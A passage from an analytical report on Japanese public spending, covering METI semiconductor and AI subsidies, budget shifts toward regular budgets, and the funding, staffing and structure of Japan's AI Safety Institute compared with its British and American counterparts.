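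Japan therefore still spends about 1.7 times as much as America relative to its economy. The gap in average annual spending is wider, because Japan's total covers three years and America's covers five. The comparison leaves out American state and local aid and Japan's tax break for chips, which opened for applications in 2025, because METI gives no estimate for either.

The German figure is harder to reproduce. The finance ministry's November slides describe about €8 billion of planned German funding for 2024. That is roughly 0.2% of Germany's GDP, half the reported 0.41%.

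Japan and the United States are closer in the share of an individual factory's cost that they cover. Japan pays a third to a half. American grants usually cover only 5% to 15%, but the 25% tax credit can bring the total to 30% to 40%.

Whether Japan's subsidies look large also depends on the measure. Share of GDP shows the burden on taxpayers, and the finance ministry is right that Japan spends a lot by that measure. But a smaller economy does not make a chip factory cheaper to build. In absolute terms, American support is about ¥14 trillion, more than three times Japan's, which supports METI's view that Japan faces much bigger spenders.

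### Unspent money and the attempted cut

The opposition Constitutional Democratic Party proposed an amendment to the FY2024 supplementary budget that would have reduced METI's main chip and AI line from ¥1,305.4 billion to ¥674.1 billion. This ¥631.3 billion cut was more than half of the ¥1,088.0 billion the party wanted to remove from the whole budget.

The attempt to cut chip funding failed. METI later reported ¥1,463.0 billion for AI models, chip technology and factories in that budget, including ¥157.6 billion from green transition bonds. Without the bonds, the total is ¥1,305.4 billion, the same as the original amount.

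In February 2025, the Communist lawmaker Kotaro Tatsumi gave parliament's budget committee a handout on the funds, *半導体基金に国費投入 7年間で5.8兆円* (辰巳, 2025). Using METI data, he showed that the three chip funds, including the programme for AI computing centres, held ¥3,384.2 billion in FY2023, more than four-fifths of the roughly ¥4.1 trillion the state had paid in since FY2019.

Much of that balance was needed for later payments. About ¥1.9 trillion had come from the FY2023 supplementary budget, which parliament passed late in the year, and METI had promised large grants that companies would draw over several years. But the finance ministry's concern about interest still applies. At 1%, borrowing ¥3.38 trillion costs about ¥34 billion a year, more than the ¥29 billion METI set aside for GENIAC.

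The advanced chip fund is a clearer case of money arriving early. METI had paid about ¥2,171 billion into it by the end of FY2024, but the six approved factory plans could use at most about ¥1,664 billion. That left around ¥500 billion with no approved plan to use it, slightly more than the ¥471.4 billion that METI had added in the FY2024 supplementary budget. In June 2025, METI still listed only those six plans, the latest from February 2024.

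### From supplementary to regular budgets

The Taipei Times reported in November 2025 that the government intended to move most new money into regular budgets the next year to make the funding more stable.

| Budget package | Supplementary, ¥ billion | Initial, ¥ billion | Total, ¥ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 supplementary and FY2025 initial | 1,463.0 | 332.8 | 1,795.8 |
| FY2025 supplementary and FY2026 initial | 252.5 | 1,239.0 | 1,491.5 |

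The total fell by about 17%, while the initial budget's share of it rose from 19% to 83%. Comparing only the initial budgets would make METI's spending seem to have almost quadrupled.

Together, the two packages provide about ¥3.3 trillion. The government had invested ¥250 billion in Rapidus shares by August 2026, so around ¥3 trillion was for grants, research and related work. That is half of the ¥6 trillion that the framework allots to such support over seven years, provided in the first three.

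### Why reports of the FY2027 request differ

Reports connected with METI's FY2027 budget request give totals from about ¥5.3 trillion to ¥7.8 trillion, but they do not all measure the same thing:

| Figure, ¥ billion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 5,700 | Chip support since 2021, as of November 2025 |
| 5,270.2 | METI's FY2025 supplementary and FY2026 initial budgets |
| 7,726.8 | An advance report of the FY2027 request |
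| 7,785.9 | The request METI published on 31 August 2026 |

The first figure, from the Taipei Times, matches the sum of the ¥3.9 trillion from FY2021 to FY2023, the FY2024 supplementary budget and the FY2025 initial budget, so it is not a request. The advance figure comes from Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget*, published 11 days before the official announcement. The Star's *Ministry seeks unprecedented US$49bil budget* (2026) rounds the final amount to ¥7.8 trillion.

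The request is about 48% larger than METI's FY2025 supplementary and FY2026 initial budgets combined, which is the comparison Reuters made. It is about two and a half times the FY2026 initial budget of ¥3,069.3 billion, but that comparison is not fair because the request includes costs that METI would normally have requested later in the year. METI included them because Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants to stop relying on supplementary budgets.

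AI and chips do not clearly explain that increase. Under a new investment quota with no ceiling, METI requested about ¥1.4 trillion for AI, chips and robots, slightly less than the ¥1.49 trillion for AI and chips in the previous package. It also made further requests without stating amounts, some of them for AI, so the final sum could be higher. Separately, METI asked for ¥150 billion to buy more Rapidus shares through the state's investment and loan programme, which would bring the government's cash investment in the company to ¥400 billion.

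The critics got part of what they wanted. Companies now have a spending plan to FY2030, most of the money goes through regular budgets, and the state receives shares in return for some of its support. The government also adopted an action plan in December 2024 to track the results of chip policy, and METI consults outside experts on it. This oversight is weaker than the council's proposal, under which independent experts would review each project and change its plan if it missed its goals.

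The government has moved away from the finance ministry's position on the size of the spending. Its long-term strategy aims for ¥370 trillion of public and private investment through FY2040 and relaxes limits on public spending, according to *Japan loosens fiscal reins for JPY370 trillion AI, semiconductor strategy* (Li, 2026). *Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push at heart of JPY370 trillion* (Yu, 2026) reports that the plan assigns ¥101.6 trillion to AI and chips. Most of METI's FY2027 request, ¥4,525 billion in Jiji's advance figures, falls under the quota without a ceiling. Moving chip aid into the regular budget has made the aid easier to plan but has not limited its size.

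## Counting the money for AI safety and for IPA

METI spends far less on AI safety than on chips or AI models. The Cabinet Office reports ¥0.38 billion for Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) in the FY2024 supplementary budget and ¥8.8 billion in the FY2025 one. The larger sum is about 3.5% of the ¥252.5 billion that METI allocated to AI and chips in the FY2025 supplementary budget. Both sums were first budgeted under the Cabinet Office, so a search of METI's budget lines can easily miss them.

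### What AISI does and who runs it

The government set up AISI in February 2024, after the United Kingdom and the United States had announced similar institutes. AISI studies the risks of AI systems, develops ways to test them and writes guides for companies. One of its main guides explains what to check when evaluating an AI system, and another covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In September 2025, AISI released a free testing tool based on the two guides, along with its source code and test data.

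AISI's secretariat is inside IPA, which METI and the Digital Agency oversee. AISI isn't an independent agency, and J-AISI (2026), the institute's own overview, lists 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations as participants. The Cabinet Office leads the council that sets government policy on AI safety. AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, who is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo, chairs the committee that oversees the institute's projects.

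This structure makes AISI's size hard to measure. The Cabinet Office counted 31 staff at AISI, including people who also work for IPA or the research institute RIKEN. The count therefore overstates AISI's full-time staff, and AISI's budget may leave out part of the pay of those who also work elsewhere.

### IPA's operating grant

METI's annual operating grant to IPA was ¥7.0 billion in the FY2023 initial budget and ¥6.9 billion in the FY2024 initial budget. METI lists the grant under digital infrastructure, training and cybersecurity, and start-ups, each time as a total of which only part applies to that heading. None of the entries gives an amount for AISI.

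AISI opened about six weeks before the end of FY2023, so very little of that year's grant could have paid for it. The grant then fell slightly in AISI's first full year. IPA may have moved money from other work to AISI, but the initial budget does not show that METI increased the grant to pay for it.

IPA also handles much larger sums for chip makers. The ¥100 billion that METI gave it in FY2025 to invest in Rapidus is more than 14 times the FY2024 operating grant. IPA's total income is therefore not a useful measure of spending on AI safety.

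### How money gets from the Cabinet Office to AISI

AISI's identifiable money comes through BRIDGE, a Cabinet Office programme that helps ministries put research results into use. It reaches AISI in four steps:

1. The programme's governing board chooses projects and sets an amount for each.
2. The Cabinet Office transfers the money to METI.
3. METI adds it to IPA's operating grant.
4. AISI, as part of IPA, hires companies to carry out studies and build tools.

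For the FY2025 supplementary budget, the board approved the projects on 22 January 2026, and the Cabinet Office scheduled the transfer to METI for 30 January. The dates come from two Cabinet Office documents, *令和7年度補正予算措置分 研究開発とSociety 5.0との橋渡しプログラム（BRIDGE）の実施方針* (2026) and *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*. The same money can appear as Cabinet Office research funding, as a transfer to METI and as part of IPA's grant, so a total should count it only once.

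In January 2025, the board allocated ¥14.01 billion through BRIDGE to seven projects on the safety of generative AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和６年度補正予算措置分 研究開発とSociety 5.0との橋渡しプログラム（BRIDGE）の実施方針* (2025). AISI's share was ¥0.38 billion, less than 3% of that. Other projects used AI to support disaster victims, run offshore fish farms and respond to accidents involving infrastructure. METI had two more projects of its own, both through NEDO, one on AI safety research and one on testing a Japanese medical model.

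A year later, BRIDGE allocated ¥30.21 billion to five AI projects. About half, ¥15 billion, went to AI and robots for shipbuilding, according to Japan's transport ministry (国土交通省). The ¥8.8 billion for AISI was about 29% of the total.

### What the money buys

The FY2024 project paid mainly for research and coordination. METI's plan, which the Cabinet Office published, covered January 2025 to March 2026. AISI was to study other countries' AI safety rules and testing tools, share its findings with the six other projects, and learn from their work in fields such as healthcare and disaster response. It would then use the common lessons to revise its guides. The plan set no target for how many guides or tools AISI would produce.

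The FY2025 money is for a larger set of products. METI described them in its plan *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) and in a robot safety plan published by the Cabinet Office. Most of the work is due by March 2027.

| Area | Who does it | Main planned outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | AISI and contractors | One guide and one tool for testing risks |
| Benchmarks | AISI and contractors | Three datasets, one evaluation program and a certification scheme |
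| Robots and other industries | AISI and companies | One industry guide and updated national guidelines for businesses |
| Robot safety research | AIST | Trials of four products or services, three technical reports, and guidance for companies |

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. METI wants benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) for problems such as bias, leaks of private information and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. In the robot project, AISI and companies are studying a robot that serves customers in a café and one that travels on public roads while a person monitors it remotely.

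The Cabinet Office's ¥8.8 billion covers robot research by AIST as well as AISI's own work. METI sends the money for the robot research directly to AIST, which works with universities and companies. The ¥8.8 billion is about 23 times the previous ¥0.38 billion, but AISI's money grew by less than that because the earlier figure covers only AISI's project.

The planned outputs are also a poor measure of quality, since one testing tool could be a small program or a system that many companies rely on. METI ultimately aims to increase private investment in AI, but it would be hard to show that a new guide or benchmark had caused companies to invest more.

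Part of the money pays for a study of how AISI could regularly test the world's most capable models before release, including preparations for a dedicated test system. The money doesn't yet cover the regular tests themselves. Under the Cabinet Office's roadmap, AISI is to build the system before it begins evaluations.

### What the government-wide totals include

The Cabinet Office's tables of AI spending by all ministries each have a heading for safety or trustworthy AI:

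| Budget | All AI, ¥ billion | Safety heading, ¥ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2025 initial | 196.9 | 0.6 | 0.3% |
| FY2025 supplementary | 438.0 | 24.0 | 5.5% |
| FY2026 initial | 502.7 | 1.1 | 0.2% |

None of these headings gives AISI's budget. The Cabinet Office's FY2025 initial table describes AISI as the central institution for AI safety but has no entry for it. The three programmes it does list all belong to the communications ministry and cost ¥0.24 billion in total. They cover AI governance, false information online and teaching people to use digital services. AISI's regular funding is included in IPA's grant.

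The ¥0.6 billion also excludes ¥0.82 billion for safety research, on making generative AI transparent and reliable, that the Cabinet Office counted under AI innovation. In its FY2026 table, the Cabinet Office lists about ¥0.8 billion for this research under AI governance instead. Without it, the safety heading would have fallen from ¥0.6 billion to about ¥0.3 billion.

The ¥24 billion in the FY2025 supplementary budget is even harder to interpret. The Cabinet Office lists AISI as part of a ¥34.1 billion line that also pays for shipbuilding robots and generative AI at regional banks. The totals again exclude programmes whose AI share is hard to extract, but the entries under the safety heading with definite amounts add up to only ¥4.73 billion. The other ¥19.3 billion or so must come from entries listed, like AISI, as part of a larger line, or from programmes that the table doesn't name. It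 may include AISI's ¥8.8 billion, but the table doesn't show whether it does.

The jump to 5.5% was also temporary. The Cabinet Office table of FY2026 requests appears to include ¥0.68 billion for AISI and its partners to work on the security of AI agents. The final ¥1.1 billion can't include that full sum, because two other programmes take up about ¥0.9 billion. METI said in January 2026 that it was bringing AISI's expansion forward, so the supplementary budget probably replaced the request.

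### Is AISI too small?

METI said in its January 2026 plan that AISI's staff and budget were too weak for the institute to do enough on safety and security. The ministry was particularly concerned about accidents involving AI agents and robots, whose causes can be hard to find. Japan had no adequate system for responding to such accidents, and METI feared that this would discourage companies from using AI.

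The Cabinet Office was more specific in its criticism, saying AISI lacked the researchers and equipment to build testing tools or evaluate models itself. AISI also didn't check models for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave, or for attempts to influence people's political views. The Cabinet Office blamed the shortage of staff and money, and said AISI had produced only guides for companies as a result.

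That last claim is too strong, because AISI had already released its testing tool. The Cabinet Office's criticism is that AISI depends on other organisations for technical work. It cited the tool as an example of work that AISI had paid NEC and other companies to do. It made a similar point about data for testing Japanese language models, which the National Institute of Informatics had produced and AISI had shared abroad under its own name.

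In December 2025, the government's draft AI plan called for immediately doubling AISI's staff of about 30, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). The final plan kept this goal and named AISI's British counterpart as a benchmark, as Saito (齊藤) noted. On 19 December, Prime Minister Takaichi told ministers to aim for a staff of 200, as in Britain. The ruling party wanted foreign AI developers to ask AISI to test their most capable models before release.

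#### The comparison with Britain

The Cabinet Office compares AISI with its British and American counterparts:

| Institute | Staff | Staff target | Budget figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 31, including shared staff | 200 | ¥0.38 billion, FY2024 supplementary |
| United Kingdom | More than 200, including 90 specialists | 300 | £100 million (about ¥20 billion), initial funding |
| United States | About 30 in 2024 | 80 | $10 million (about ¥1.5 billion), FY2024 |

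The budget figures make Japan look weaker than it was by 2026. They put Britain's initial funding at more than 50 times Japan's, but Japan's figure leaves out AISI's share of IPA's grant and the later ¥8.8 billion. With the ¥8.8 billion included, the ratio falls to just over two to one. The ¥8.8 billion is also nearly six times the American figure for 2024. None of these sums is a good guide to a normal year, since the British figure is start-up funding and Japan's ¥8.8 billion comes from one supplementary budget and includes AIST's research.

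In October 2026, the British government announced another £120 million for its institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At the Cabinet Office's exchange rate, that is about ¥24 billion, well over twice Japan's ¥8.8 billion.

The gap in staff is clearer. AISI's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026) puts the institute's staff at about 30 in March 2026, compared with about 200 in Britain and about 60 each in the United States and the European Union's AI Office. The estimate for the United States is twice the Cabinet Office's figure from 2024.

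Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, needs more people partly because it does different work. It does its own research on what advanced AI can do and how to reduce the risks. It also tests the most powerful models before release, and has special access to them and priority access to computing power. Japan's AISI has mostly helped Japanese companies check their own systems. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with the American developer Anthropic to share information on evaluating models and develop tests, but the Cabinet Office's list of areas of cooperation doesn't include testing Anthropic's models before release.

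#### The case for a small institute

A small institute can also make sense if it draws on other organizations' expertise. AISI's partners include AIST, RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics and a national communications laboratory, all of which already study AI. If AISI built its own laboratory for each subject, it could duplicate their work and compete with them for scarce specialists.

The Cabinet Office's April 2026 proposal for a "Japan model" builds on this approach. Companies and public researchers would develop safety tests together, companies would use them to check their own products, and AISI would help the government write guidance or rules where needed. More than 30 organisations have already joined AISI's working group on practical trials, and about ten companies advise AISI on the testing tool.

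This approach suits robots and Japanese-language AI, where companies and research institutes have data and experience that AISI lacks. It also fits Japan's AI policy, which relies mainly on voluntary action. But coordination requires people and authority too. The Cabinet Office said AISI only used the research institutes' results and had not managed to direct their work. AISI complained that it was hard to act quickly with so many organisations involved and different rules for handling information.

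The Japan model also goes beyond coordination, because the Cabinet Office wants AISI itself to be able to evaluate AI. Testing whether a new model could help someone make chemical weapons, for example, requires specialists, secure equipment and the developer's cooperation. An institute of 30 people could write useful guides with its partners' help, but it is too small to also test the world's leading models regularly.

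### Staff and money in 2026

The Cabinet Office's April 2026 roadmap sets AISI a target of 60 staff in FY2026 and 100 by FY2028. The later target is half the 200 people that the prime minister asked for.

AISI has trouble hiring because specialists are scarce and public-sector rules limit what it can pay. METI and IPA have been working on rules that would allow higher and more flexible salaries. The Cabinet Office also asked ministries to lend AISI staff for one or two years, starting between April and July 2026. It planned for about 13 people, including three for administration and three for security. AISI would still have to find more than half of the 30 or so additional staff elsewhere.

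By July 2026, AISI had reduced its six teams to three: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. Its overview from that month gives no staff number, so it doesn't show how close the institute was to 60.

AISI's funding may be a bigger obstacle to long-term growth. METI's plans for the ¥8.8 billion run only until March 2027, while permanent researchers need salaries every year. The ruling party proposed regular operating grants from both the Cabinet Office and METI, with the Cabinet Office sharing responsibility for AISI. That would require a legal change, which the Cabinet Office was still considering in April 2026. By then, METI had moved most of its new chip money into the regular budget, but AISI's expansion still depended on a supplementary budget.
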